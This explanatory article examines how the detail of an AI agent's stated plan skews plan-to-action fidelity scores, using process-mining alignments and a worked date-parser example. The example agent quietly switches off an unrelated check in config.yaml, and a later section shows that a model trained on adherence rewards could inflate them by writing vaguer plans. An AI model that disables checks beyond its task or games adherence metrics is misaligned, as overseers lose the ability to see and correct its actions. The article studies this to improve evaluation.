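# How the level of detail in an agent's plan distorts plan-to-action fidelity scores

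## What a plan-to-action fidelity score measures

A plan-to-action fidelity score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how closely an AI agent's actions followed a plan. Researchers and software companies compute these scores for language-model agents, which use a large language model to work on a task over many turns by operating other software.

The model can open a file or run a test only by writing a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. The surrounding program, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, executes the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and picks the next call, repeating this until it stops or runs out of budget. A test of "an agent" therefore tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

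A trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in one run. Some companies also include the model's reasoning, but only the calls matter for fidelity because they record what the agent did rather than what it wrote. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message reports that the flight is booked, which doesn't establish that a reservation exists in the database.

A stated plan is a list of steps in ordinary language. The agent may write it before acting, or a developer may put it in the agent's instructions. In the usual setup, nothing forces the agent to follow the plan, and *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as only advisory. Some agents have no visible plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had to leave plan-following out of its tests of a coding agent and a commercial data-analysis agent because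 neither agent's traces contained explicit planning steps.

### Reasons for scoring fidelity

Sometimes a person has read only the plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the model explores the code and drafts a plan, and the program normally blocks edits until the user approves it. The coding agent in xAI's *Plan Mode* also drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and then review each edit, or approve it and start auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request, reach unrecognized infrastructure or appear to come from hostile text the agent has read. A user who picks auto mode has agreed to the plan but not to any particular edit, and so has good reason to care whether the edits match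 the plan.

Fidelity also matters to people who only study agents, because a correct result does not show how the agent got it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, note that an agent may reach its goal by an inefficient route, from memory or by chance. Liu and colleagues measure plan-following partly to tell whether success came from sound strategy or leaked benchmark answers. Plan-following is indirect evidence of this, because an agent that had memorized a fix could still go through every step of the plan before applying it.

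Developers use the score for a more practical purpose, to find out where a run went wrong. OpenAI's *Trace grading* argues that graded traces in general give more insight into why an agent succeeds or fails than black-box tests do. In a study by Jia and colleagues, human annotators assigned one or more causes to each of 281 errors that experts had marked in 59 traces of a web-research agent. Failure to follow the plan accounted for 65 errors, and a poor plan for 14. Among the 129 errors that the experts had rated high-impact, the counts were 52 and 3. A developer who improved that system's plans would have been working on the smaller problem. The traces come from one agent design, so the proportions may not carry over to others.

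Anthropic reports that checking for specific tool calls in a specific order is "too rigid", since agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. It advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. This is a good argument against using fidelity as a substitute for success, but it is weaker when a user approved the plan, because a departure can then matter even if the result is fine.

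### Fidelity, plan quality and success

Fidelity measures how closely the agent's trace follows its plan. Plan quality measures how well the plan serves the goal, and a judge can assess it before the agent acts. Task success measures how well the final state of the world meets the goal. Any of the three can be high while another is low.

An agent can follow its plan completely and still fail the task. Oota and colleagues ran three models on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In one setup, the agent carried out its plan one step at a time and could revise the remaining steps. All three models completed every step of their plans, yet they succeeded on only 55% to 66% of the tasks. Full completion is easier to reach when agents can revise their plans, so the perfect completion rate somewhat overstates their fidelity.

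Some runs in the same experiments succeeded without fidelity to the plan. In another setup, the model wrote a plan and then acted in a generic loop with the plan merely present in its context. With Qwen3.6-35B, about 24% of runs followed the plan's steps in order, while 54% succeeded. Even if every run that followed its plan succeeded, at least about 30% of runs succeeded without a confirmed match to the plan.

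Rated plan quality was also only weakly correlated with success. A judge model rated the plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the execution. For the model DeepSeek-V4, plans averaged 2.84 in both the step-by-step setup and the generic loop, but the success rates were 64% and 48%. Across individual tasks, the correlations between rated quality and success all lay between -0.181 and 0.181, so nobody could have predicted these agents' success from the ratings of their plans. These correlations probably understate the value of a good plan, because nine of the ten average ratings were above 2.4, which left little variation in quality to compare with success.

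### Four ways to compute the score

Every score below starts from a mapping of tool calls to the plan steps they carry out. The plan has m steps and the trace has n calls. A plan step is matched if at least one call carries it out, and a call is covered if some plan step accounts for it.

Step coverage is the share of the plan that the agent carried out:

step coverage = matched steps / m

It falls when the agent leaves out something in the plan. Oota and colleagues report this quantity under the name plan adherence.

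Call coverage looks from the other side, at the share of the agent's activity that the plan accounts for:

call coverage = covered calls / n

It falls when the agent does something that no plan step accounts for, whether or not it also does everything in the plan.

The all-or-nothing score is stricter:

all-or-nothing score = 1 if calls match every plan step in the plan's order, otherwise 0

Extra calls between the matched ones don't lower the score. Oota and colleagues remove any plan text that names no action, then use this kind of rule for the generic loop.

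Commercial tools offer metrics similar to all three. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines a recall metric that corresponds to step coverage, a precision metric that corresponds to call coverage, and an in-order match that corresponds to the all-or-nothing score. These metrics compare the agent's calls with a reference list of expected tool calls, so both lists use the same unit. But the writer of a stated plan chooses its unit, so one step may stand for a single call or for twenty. A plan's granularity is the amount of action that a single step covers.

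The last of the four, the alignment score, counts omissions and additions together:

alignment score = 1 − (unmatched steps + uncovered calls) / (m + n)

The score comes from process mining, which studies how organizations work by analysing the logs their computer systems keep. Analysts compare the logged events with a model of how the process should run. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. The analyst finds the permitted sequence of activities closest to what happened and aligns the two. Matching an event with an activity adds no penalty. An event with no counterpart in the model adds a penalty, as does a required activity with no counterpart in the log. The degree of fit is 1 minus the ratio of the best alignment's total penalty to the worst-case penalty. If each unpaired item adds a penalty of 1 and the plan is a simple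 list, the worst case is that nothing pairs up, which gives a total penalty of m + n and therefore the formula above.

The alignment score is also tied to the two coverages. As long as all three use the same mapping, a little rearranging gives:

alignment score = (m × step coverage + n × call coverage) / (m + n)

The alignment score is an average of the two coverages, weighted by the lengths of the plan and the trace. When the plan is short and the trace is long, the score depends mostly on call coverage.

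In one of the runs that Oota and colleagues print, the plan had six steps: go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine, put the mug in it. The agent took seven actions, one for each step plus a visit to a second countertop, where it found the mug. If the mapping leaves one of the two countertop visits uncovered, step coverage is 6/6 = 1, call coverage is 6/7 or about 0.86, the all-or-nothing score is 1, and the alignment score is 1 − 1/13, about 0.92. If the mapping instead treats both visits as part of going to the countertop, all four scores are 1.

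Neither reading is wrong, and people disagree about such cases. Two annotators independently judged whether 100 ALFWorld runs had preserved their plans, and they agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. So a fidelity score can look more exact than the judgments it is based on.

### One run and three plans

Consider a coding agent whose task is to fix a failing test of a program's date parser. It makes 12 tool calls:

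1. search for parse_date
2. open dates.py
3. open test_dates.py
4. run that test (it fails)
5. edit dates.py
6. run the test (it fails)
7. edit dates.py
8. run the test (it passes)
9. open config.yaml
10. edit config.yaml to switch off an unrelated check
11. run the full test suite
12. submit

Most of this is ordinary debugging. The first edit failed and the second worked. In calls 9 and 10, however, the agent changed a setting unrelated to dates, and a grader that checked only the date test would still record a success.

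Now suppose that the agent had stated one of these plans before it began:

| Plan | Steps | Average calls per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse, 2 steps | (1) find the fault; (2) fix it and check the fix | 6 |
| Middle, 5 steps | (1) locate the function; (2) reproduce the failure; (3) edit the function; (4) check the change; (5) submit | 2.4 |
| Detailed, 10 steps | (1) search; (2) open dates.py; (3) open the test file; (4) run the test; (5) edit dates.py; (6) run the test; (7) view the diff; (8) run the linter; (9) run the full suite; (10) submit | 1.2 |

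The detailed plan includes checking the diff, which lists the lines the agent has changed, and running a linter, a program that checks code for stylistic and simple logical faults. The agent did neither. The detailed plan also includes one edit and two runs of the test, but the agent needed two edits and three runs. None of the three plans mentions config.yaml.

The trace is the same in all three cases, so any difference between its scores comes from the plans. Part of such a difference is fair, because someone who approved the detailed plan had reason to expect a linter run that never happened, while someone who approved the coarse plan did not. Part of it is harder to defend, because hardly anyone who approved the detailed plan would object to a second edit after the first one failed. None of the plans mentions the change to config.yaml, which is probably what a reviewer would most want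 to know about. Yet the same run can score 1 against the coarse plan and 0 against the detailed one, so a reader could conclude little from a single published fidelity figure without knowing which plan was used.

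## How plan steps map onto tool calls

To interpret a fidelity score, readers need to know both which plan the evaluator used and how the evaluator mapped its steps onto tool calls. Two evaluators who map the date-parser run differently can rank its three plans in opposite orders, even if they agree on everything the agent did.

### Kinds of mapping

| Relation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| One step, one call | "Search" in the detailed plan, and call 1 |
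| One step, many calls | "Find the fault" in the coarse plan, and calls 1 to 4 |
| Many steps, one call | "Search", "edit dates.py" and "run the test" in the detailed plan, and a single script that does all three |
| Many steps, many calls | "Locate the function" in the middle plan takes calls 1 to 4, and call 4 also carries out "reproduce the failure" |
| Step with no call | "Run the linter" in the detailed plan |
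| Call with no step | Call 10, the edit to config.yaml, under the middle or detailed plan |

The script is hypothetical, since the agent in the example made a separate call for each action. But some agents do nearly everything by script. Jia and colleagues tested a coding agent, CodeAct, that works mostly through one tool, a Python environment. If an evaluator matches each call to only one step, a script that searches, edits and tests will appear to skip two steps, although the agent did all three.

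Calls 7 and 8, the second edit and the test run after it, are revisits, meaning that they return to a step an earlier call already carried out. The mapping must therefore allow many calls per step, and it must allow those calls to be apart, because call 6 comes between the two edits. Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues (2025) review methods that translate low-level records into business activities in *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning*, and note that some assume each activity accounts for one unbroken stretch of events, which rules out such a mapping.

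### Hand-written rules

The simplest way to map tool calls to plan steps is to list which kinds of call carry out each step. Liu and colleagues did this for a plan of four broad steps: navigate, reproduce, patch and validate. Inspecting a file or directory counts as navigation, and editing application code counts as patching. Writing or running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it, so the same command can carry out different steps at different points in a run. When the agent writes Python code and runs it immediately, a program parses the code for file changes and signs of a test, such as assertions or an imported testing library. Calls that fit none of the steps, such as checking which packages are installed, get the label "general".

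These rules allow an agent to return to an earlier step. Liu and colleagues print one run in which the agent navigated, took two actions to reproduce the bug, patched the code, took three actions to validate the patch, then patched and validated again. The run still counts as fully compliant because the order check uses only the first appearance of each step.

Rules are consistent and open to inspection, but they work only for the cases their writer had in mind. Liu and colleagues treat running a test that already exists in the repository as regression testing, which lies outside their standard plan. That is reasonable when a bug report arrives without a test and the agent has to write one. In the date-parser run, the failing test already exists, so calls 4, 6, 8 and 11 would belong to no step. "Reproduce the failure" and "check the change" would then go unmatched, and the middle plan's step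 coverage would fall from 1 to 0.6, even though the agent did both. Opening config.yaml would still count as navigation, because inspecting any file does.

### Matching algorithms

A program can pair two lists of calls by similarity. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the calls a model makes with a reference list for the same task. Its program writes out each call's tool name and arguments as text, then converts the text into a vector using a language model trained to place similar sentences close together. It considers only pairs of calls to the same tool and rejects pairs whose similarity falls below a threshold. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one, then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total dissimilarity.

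This matching doesn't depend on the order of the calls, so a correct call can still be matched after several failed attempts. The failed attempts themselves stay unmatched because each reference call can be matched only once. This limits the score of any model that makes many calls. The reference runs in M³-Bench average about 6.3 calls (1,337 calls over 211 runs), while GPT-5 averaged 14.8. GPT-5's precision, the share of its calls that were matched, was 0.26, and it could not have exceeded about 0.43 even if every reference call had been matched.

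Zhou and colleagues separately measure how a model groups its calls into turns, each of which can contain several calls. If the model's matches for the calls in one reference turn are spread over k turns, that reference turn gets a coherence of 1/k. Another measure falls when the model merges calls from different reference turns into one turn. A developer can therefore distinguish a model that made the wrong calls from one that grouped the right calls differently.

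If the order of the plan matters, the evaluator needs a match in which no two pairs cross. Let L(i, j) be the largest number of such pairs among the first i steps and the first j calls. Dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller ones, fills in a table of these values:

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if step i and call j fit each other

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1) if they don't

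L is 0 whenever i or j is 0. For the detailed plan and the date-parser run, the table has 10 × 12 entries and the last is 8. If the agent had submitted before running the full test suite, the order-preserving match would have to drop one of those two pairs and L would be 7, while the Hungarian algorithm would still match 8 pairs.

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses the same kind of match to compare a plan written by a language model with a correct one. It combines the length of the longest sequence of actions the two share in the same order, allowing gaps, and the length of the longest shared sequence without gaps. For the detailed plan, these lengths would be 8 and 6, because the agent followed the first six steps exactly and departed from the plan only after its first edit failed.

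### Alignments in process mining

The alignment score uses alignments, which extend this kind of match to plans with choices and repetitions. In *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics*, Rehse, Pufahl and colleagues (2022) break an alignment into synchronous moves (an event paired with an activity), log moves (an event with no counterpart) and model moves (a required activity with no counterpart). For a plan and a trace, these are matched, trace-only and plan-only moves, and only the last two are penalized.

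With the detailed plan, calls 1 to 4 match steps 1 to 4. One cheapest alignment of the rest is this:

| Plan step | Call | Move | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit dates.py | 5. Edit dates.py | Matched | 0 |
| Run the test | 6. Run the test | Matched | 0 |
| – | 7. Edit dates.py | Trace-only | 1 |
| – | 8. Run the test | Trace-only | 1 |
| – | 9. Open config.yaml | Trace-only | 1 |
| – | 10. Edit config.yaml | Trace-only | 1 |
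| View the diff | – | Plan-only | 1 |
| Run the linter | – | Plan-only | 1 |
| Run the full suite | 11. Run the full suite | Matched | 0 |
| Submit | 12. Submit | Matched | 0 |

The total penalty is 6 and the worst case is 22, so the score is 1 − 6/22, or about 0.73. When the plan is a simple list and every unmatched item adds a penalty of 1, the alignment score equals 2L/(m + n), where L is the number of pairs in the best order-preserving match. Here the formula gives 16/22.

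Equal costs treat switching off a check in config.yaml and rerunning a test as equally serious, but this is a choice, and an evaluator who disagrees can assign a higher cost to switching off the check. Swapped steps also have a higher cost than people might expect. *Conformance checking* (Dunzer, Stierle and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the model requires b and then d, but the record contains d and then b. The alignment pairs the two d's and reports b as both missing and extra, so the swap has a cost of 2, the same as leaving out one activity and adding an unrelated one.

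A trace may have more than one optimal alignment. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (Tax, 2019) shows two for the same trace. With the middle plan, "check the change" can pair with call 6, call 8 or call 11, and all three alignments are optimal. They give the same score but leave different calls unexplained, which matters to a developer who uses the list of unexplained calls to find where a run went wrong.

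An analyst can allow revisits by adding loops to the model. If the detailed plan lets the agent go back from "run the test" to "edit dates.py", calls 7 and 8 become matched moves and the total alignment cost falls from 6 to 4. Adding a loop cannot raise the cost, because all the previous alignments remain possible.

### A language model as judge

Matching calls to steps with a rule or algorithm requires a test of whether a call fits a step, and that test is hard to write for a step like "find the fault". Many evaluators therefore give the plan and the trace to a language model and ask it for a grade. Jia and colleagues' Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) framework uses a separate judge for each of several qualities, including plan adherence.

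The plan adherence judge receives the whole trace. Its instructions are to find the plan first, by looking for sections labelled as plans and otherwise inferring it from the agent's written thinking. It must not fill gaps in the plan from what the agent went on to do. It then lists the deviations, cites the part of the trace where each occurred, and does the same for any revised plan. Finally it gives a grade from 0 to 3:

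- A 3 requires the agent to have completed every step correctly and in full, with no step skipped, reordered or modified without explicit reasoning. Any deviation needs a stated justification and an unforeseen external cause.
- A 1 or 2 means that the agent carried out most steps faithfully, and that minor deviations or partly completed steps have plausible explanations.
- A 0 means that the agent omitted several steps, performed them out of order or replaced them with unplanned actions, with no meaningful attempt to explain why.

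The date-parser run shows how much the rubric leaves to the judge. Under the detailed plan, the agent completed eight of ten steps, which fits "most steps", but it left out the other two without explanation, which fits the description of a 0. Under the coarse plan, the same run could easily earn a 3. The rubric mainly covers what happened to the planned steps and mentions unplanned actions only as replacements for them, so the edit to config.yaml would lower the grade only if the judge considered it a deviation.

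Jia and colleagues compared grades from the judge, running on Claude Sonnet 4, with human grades for the same 59 web-research traces, in which experts had marked errors. One person graded the traces and another verified the grades. With grades 1 and 2 merged, the judge and the human agreed on 86.4% of the traces. On the original scale, their grades were within one point on all but one trace. The correlation was 0.917, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.77. The judge was fairly consistent across five repeated runs, with an agreement of 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

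These are good results, but they concern the grade for a whole trace. A judge and a person can both give a 2 while disagreeing about which calls carried out which steps, and Agent GPA doesn't require the judge to write a complete mapping. The closest evidence is that the judge correctly located 56 of the 65 plan-following errors in the trace.

Zhou and colleagues decided against using a language-model judge to pair calls, partly because a grade doesn't include a list of pairs that people can check. They add that judges may give higher scores to models trained like themselves and to long explanations, even when the tool use was wrong, and may rarely check whether a call's arguments were right. They still used a panel of four judges to assess more broadly whether the model completed the task. Their objections are weaker for plans in ordinary language, because a similarity score may be no better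 than a judge at determining whether opening a file helped to "find the fault".

### The same run under two mapping rules

One-to-one matching pairs each plan step with at most one tool call, and each call with at most one step. The permissive rule used here lets a step match any number of calls, including revisits.

| Score | Coarse (2 steps) | Middle (5 steps) | Detailed (10 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
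| Alignment score, one-to-one | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Alignment score, permissive | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Call coverage, one-to-one | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Call coverage, permissive | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Step coverage, either rule | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| All-or-nothing score, either rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under one-to-one matching, the coarse plan's two steps match two of the twelve calls and leave ten unmatched, so call coverage is 2/12 and the alignment score is 1 − 10/14. The middle plan's five steps match five calls and leave seven unmatched, so coverage is 5/12 and the alignment score is 1 − 7/17. Eight of the detailed plan's ten steps match calls, leaving two steps and four calls unmatched, so coverage is 8/12 and the alignment score is 1 − 6/22.

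Under the permissive rule, the coarse plan matches all twelve calls, so its call coverage and alignment score are both 1. "Find the fault" covers calls 1 to 4, and "fix it and check the fix" covers the rest, including the change to config.yaml. In the middle plan, "locate the function" covers calls 1 to 3, "reproduce the failure" covers call 4, "edit the function" covers calls 5 and 7, "check the change" covers calls 6, 8 and 11, and "submit" covers call 12. Only the two config.yaml calls are unmatched, so call coverage is 10/12 and the alignment score is 1 − 2/17. The detailed plan leaves the same two calls unmatched, since calls 7 and 8 now count as revisits, but it also has two unmatched steps. Its call coverage is also 10/12, but its alignment score is 1 − 4/22.

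Step coverage and the all-or-nothing score don't change with the rule, because neither penalizes extra calls. The agent carried out every step of the coarse and middle plans in order. It skipped two of the detailed plan's ten steps, the diff and the linter, so that plan's all-or-nothing score is 0.

When one step can match many calls, the alignment score falls as the plan gets more detailed, so a coarse plan inflates it. When each step can match only one call, the score rises with detail and the coarse plan does worst, which has little to do with the agent's behaviour. A one-to-one match can't contain more pairs than the shorter list has items, so the score can't exceed twice the length of the shorter list divided by m + n. For an agent making twelve calls, this ceiling is 4/14 with the coarse plan and 10/17 with the middle plan, and the run reached it in both cases.

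One-to-one matching therefore favours plans with about as many steps as the trace has calls, not detailed plans as such. If the agent had done its work in one script and then submitted, the trace would have two calls, and the ceilings would be 1.00 for the coarse plan, 0.57 for the middle plan and 0.33 for the detailed plan.

### Calls that fit more than one step

A call may fit two steps even after an evaluator has chosen a rule. In the date-parser run, call 4 runs the failing test, which reproduces the failure. If the error message includes the name of the faulty function, the call also helps locate the fault.

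Process miners meet the same problem when the log records small actions and the model describes larger activities. In an example from Fazzinga and colleagues, a hospital logs six events: contacting the patient, gathering clinical data, taking blood, measuring blood pressure, taking a temperature and inserting a cannula. The activities of interest are preparation, hospitalization and pre-surgery. The first two events belong to preparation and the cannula to pre-surgery, but taking a temperature can happen during any of the three activities, so here it could belong to hospitalization or pre-surgery. Knowledge of the process can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. For example, if pre-surgery must begin within three events of the end of preparation, taking the temperature must belong to pre-surgery.

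Where no such rule exists, an evaluator can keep all the readings. Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020), in *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, let an event carry a set of possible activities instead of one. They consider every ordinary trace the uncertain one could represent, find the alignment of each with the smallest total penalty for mismatches, and report the lowest and highest of these totals.

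If a step can have many calls but each call can belong to only one step, call 4 can be matched to the middle plan in two ways. If it counts as reproducing the failure, all five steps have a call and the alignment score is 0.88, as in the table. If it counts as helping to locate the function, and test runs after an edit count only as checks, then no call reproduces the failure. Step coverage falls to 0.8, the alignment score falls to 1 − 3/17, or 0.82, and the all-or-nothing score falls from 1 to 0. An honest report of this run would give the alignment score as 0.82 to 0.88 and would not give a single all-or-nothing score.

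An evaluator could also let call 4 carry out both steps, which gives 0.88 again. But Fazzinga and colleagues find that most existing methods assign each event to a single activity even when several are possible, and that this loses information. A program that picks the alignment with the lowest total penalty across all readings will also return 0.88, because it settles every ambiguity in the agent's favour.

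The number of readings grows quickly with the number of calls. Ten calls with two possible steps each have 1,024 readings. Pegoraro and colleagues developed a faster way to find the lowest cost than listing every reading. Fazzinga and colleagues train a model on labelled traces to estimate how likely each reading is, then discard readings that break rules about the process.

For the coarse plan, it is unclear whether some calls fit any step. "Fix it and check the fix" doesn't name any files, so a lenient evaluator can include the change to config.yaml and a strict one can leave it out. A strict evaluator might also leave out the final submission, since the plan never mentions it. The permissive alignment score is 1.00 if the step includes the two config.yaml calls and the submission, 0.86 without the config.yaml calls, and 0.79 without all three. The middle plan scores 0.88, so the coarse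 plan ranks first on permissive alignment only if the change to config.yaml counts as part of the fix.

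## Why coarse plans raise the score

The coarse plan scored best in the date-parser run when each plan step could match many calls. A short proof shows that, on any trace, a less restrictive plan gets an all-or-nothing score at least as high as a more restrictive one.

### Permitted traces

A plan divides all possible traces into those that would count as following it and those that wouldn't. Call the traces that would count the plan's permitted traces, and write them T(P) for a plan P. Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions*, treat a process model in the same way, as the set of traces it allows. Recall, in their sense, is the fraction of observed behaviour that the model allows. The simplest version counts distinct traces:

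recall = observed traces that the model permits / all observed traces

For a single run, this recall is 1 if the plan permits the trace and 0 if it doesn't. The all-or-nothing score is the same kind of recall, but it allows extra calls.

Syring and colleagues evaluate existing measures against a list of propositions that a good measure should satisfy. One of them, RecPro1, is that letting a model permit more behaviour can never lower its recall:

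if T(A) ⊆ T(B), then recall(A) ≤ recall(B)

They mark it as having broad support among process miners. It holds for the simple recall above because the denominator doesn't depend on the model. B permits every observed trace that A permits, and perhaps others, so its numerator is at least as large as A's.

The three plans for the date-parser task form a chain of this kind. Any trace that follows the detailed plan also follows the middle one, because searching and opening files locates the function, running the test reproduces the failure, and the later test runs, the diff and the linter all check the change. Any trace that follows the middle plan also follows the coarse one, if submitting counts as part of the fix. So:

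T(detailed) ⊆ T(middle) ⊆ T(coarse)

On any trace the agent could produce, whether it acts carefully or recklessly, the all-or-nothing score for the coarse plan is therefore at least as high as for the middle plan, which is at least as high as for the detailed plan. The actual scores were 1, 1 and 0.

The condition concerns what a plan permits, and the number of steps is only a rough guide to that. "Find the fault, then change nothing except dates.py" has two steps, but it rules out the edit to config.yaml, so it has no guaranteed advantage over a longer plan that allows changes to other files.

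The proposition doesn't apply to one-to-one matching, which ranked the three plans in the opposite order. Under that method, a trace must have exactly two calls to get full marks against the coarse plan and exactly ten against the detailed plan, so neither plan's set of full-mark traces contains the other's.

### Scores with partial credit

The alignment score gives partial credit, so it needs a separate argument. Adding a loop to a plan can't make the best alignment worse. Syring and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any change that makes a model allow more behavior, and they conclude that alignment-based recall satisfies RecPro1.

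Their argument covers the penalty but not the number it is divided by. Suppose a developer loosens the detailed plan to "carry out these ten steps, or just submit". The best alignment of the date-parser run still has a penalty of 6. But if the evaluator takes the worst case from the shortest permitted trace, the worst-case penalty falls from 12 + 10 = 22 to 12 + 1 = 13. The score then drops from 0.73 to 0.54, although the plan permits more. A more permissive plan never gets a higher penalty, so its score cannot fall if both plans' penalties are divided by the same number.

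Some measures violate the proposition more clearly, including three of the seven recall measures that Syring and colleagues examined. One compares tables of which activities can follow which, and any difference between the log's table and the model's lowers the score. In their example, adding an activity to the model lowers this score from 0.83 to 0.71. The measure avoids the bias towards permissive models because it also penalizes behaviour that the model permits but is absent from the log, which makes it partly a measure of precision.

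*Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (2018) defines separate precision and recall measures that are guaranteed to change in the right direction. They also work for specifications that permit infinitely many traces, such as a plan with the step "find the fault", which sets no limit on how many files the agent may open.

### The same plan in different words

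Under BehPro, two models that permit the same traces should get the same score, however they are drawn or worded. For recall, this follows from RecPro1. If T(A) and T(B) are equal, each contains the other, so neither plan's recall can be lower than the other's.

Step coverage fails this test. Take the detailed plan and write its ten actions as three numbered items:

1. search, open dates.py, open the test file, run the test
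2. edit dates.py, run the test
3. view the diff, run the linter, run the full suite, submit

The three-step plan allows and requires the same actions as the ten-step plan, and the agent skipped the same two actions in each case. Step coverage is 0.8 with ten steps. With three, it is 1 if one call is enough to match a step, because the agent did at least part of each one. If a step counts only when the agent has done all of it, coverage is 0.67.

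Syring and colleagues find a similar fault in token replay, an older method that moves markers through a diagram of the process and counts how many are missing. Adding a redundant element to the diagram doesn't change what the process permits, but it may cause the method to count the same deviation twice.

A plan's level of detail affects its score in two ways. Regrouping the same actions into more or fewer items changes some scores, even though the plan still permits the same actions. An evaluator can prevent this by splitting every item into single actions before scoring. Replacing the actions with a goal such as "find the fault" changes what the plan permits, and splitting can't undo that because the text no longer contains the actions.

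### A plan that permits everything

The extreme case is a plan such as "do whatever it takes". Syring and colleagues describe its equivalent in process mining, a model that allows any sequence of activities. One of their propositions is that recall should be 1 whenever the model permits every observed trace, so this model has perfect recall on any log. They note that a simple model with perfect recall and poor precision is very easy to create and "provides no insights".

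An agent that states no plan is in much the same position, since it has nothing to violate. DeepEval, a software library for testing language-model applications, includes a metric for plan adherence. According to DeepEval's *Plan Adherence*, the default version has a language model extract the task and the plan from the trace and judge how well the agent's actions fit. If the trace contains no statement that clearly defines or implies a plan, the metric passes with a score of 1.

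This is logically defensible, but it can inflate an average. Suppose 40 of 100 runs show no plan and score 1, while the other 60 average 0.6. The overall average is 0.76, and a developer could raise it to 1 by hiding the plans in those 60 runs too. DeepEval warns that an unexpected perfect score usually means the trace isn't showing the agent's reasoning. Jia and colleagues leave plan-following out for agents without explicit plans, which is safer because readers can't mistake a missing score for a good one.

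DeepEval also offers a mode in which a separate model, Jev, answers three multiple-choice questions about the trace. Half the score depends on whether the agent carried out every planned step in order, a quarter on whether it took any major action outside the plan, and a quarter on how strictly it followed the plan overall. A run without a plan again scores 1. If a favourable answer to the question about planned steps counts as 1, a run that completes them all in order gets at least 0.5, the default pass mark, whatever else it did. With the middle plan, the date-parser run would therefore pass even if Jev detected the change to config.yaml and gave the run the worst possible answer on both other questions.

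### How the change to config.yaml disappears

If the coarse plan is read generously, "fix it and check the fix" includes switching off the unrelated check in config.yaml, so a reviewer who asks for the calls the plan doesn't explain gets an empty list.

The middle plan has "edit the function" instead, which does not cover editing a settings file. The list then contains exactly the two calls a reviewer would want to see.

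The list of uncovered calls is more useful than the coverage score. Call coverage under the middle plan was 0.83, and it would have been the same if the agent's two uncovered calls had been to open a README file and list a directory. In a run of 60 calls, two uncovered calls would give a coverage of 58/60, or 0.97, which few people would investigate. The middle plan also helps only if the score penalizes extra calls, which the all-or-nothing score doesn't.

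A stricter evaluator could refuse to count the change as part of the fix even under the coarse plan. But to decide this, the evaluator has to open config.yaml, see what the check does and judge whether switching it off could have helped with the date parser. The score was supposed to make this review unnecessary. The evaluator also settles the question after the run, although the user who approved the plan may have assumed it was already settled.

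### Whether a followed vague plan inflates anything

One could argue that a score of 1 is correct here. The agent planned to find the fault, fix it and check the fix, and it did all three. If the plan was too vague, that is a flaw in the plan. Process miners would agree with the score, since they want recall to be 1 whenever the model allows all the observed behavior.

This defence of the score is correct, but the score can mislead people who use it to draw conclusions about the agent. Knowing that an agent kept its plan may tell a reader little about the agent if the plan was coarse.

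Suppose a developer has 100 runs on similar tasks, and in 10 of them the agent changed an unrelated setting. The coarse plan, read generously, permits all 100 runs, so learning that the agent kept to it in a given run leaves the chance of an unrelated change at 10%. Now suppose that, if every call must belong to a step, the middle plan permits 80 of the runs and none of those 10. Learning that the agent kept to this plan lowers the chance to zero.

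Coarse plans also distort comparisons between agents. An agent that writes coarse plans can rank higher on fidelity than one that writes detailed plans, even when the two produce identical traces. The ranking would then mislead a buyer who used it to judge which agent does what it says it will do, even though every score was correct.

The objection is stronger when the agent doesn't yet know enough to be specific. Before it has read any code, an agent often can't know which file contains the fault, so a ten-step plan would be partly guesswork, and "Find the fault" may be the most accurate plan it can write. But it can still be definite about what it will alter, even if it is vague about how it will search. Adding "and change only the code that parses dates" would have been enough to expose the change to config.yaml.

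### Rewarding adherence

So far we have assumed that the plan is fixed and the agent has no incentive to raise its score. If developers instead train a model to get high adherence scores, and the same model writes the plans, it can raise its reward by following its plans better or by writing plans that are easier to follow. If broader plans don't reduce its success on the task, nothing in the reward penalizes them.

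Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, put an adherence score into training. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn higher rewards, to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on household simulations, word puzzles and similar text-based tasks. One model both writes a plan and carries it out, revising the later steps as it goes. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, rates each action from 0 to 2 for adherence:

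- A 2 requires the action to adhere strictly to the plan's guidance and to fit its objectives.
- A 1 allows minor deviations. If the plan suggests several tools, using one relevant tool can be enough, as long as this doesn't contradict the overall guidance.
- A 0 is for actions that depart from or contradict the plan, and for garbled or irrelevant output.

The rubric doesn't account for how much the plan permits. The edit to config.yaml should earn a 0 if the current step is "edit the function", but it could plausibly earn a 2 if the step is "fix it and check the fix", because that step has no narrower objective for the edit to miss. The judge receives the task, the plan, the position in the plan and the action, but no instruction to lower the rating when almost any action would have qualified.

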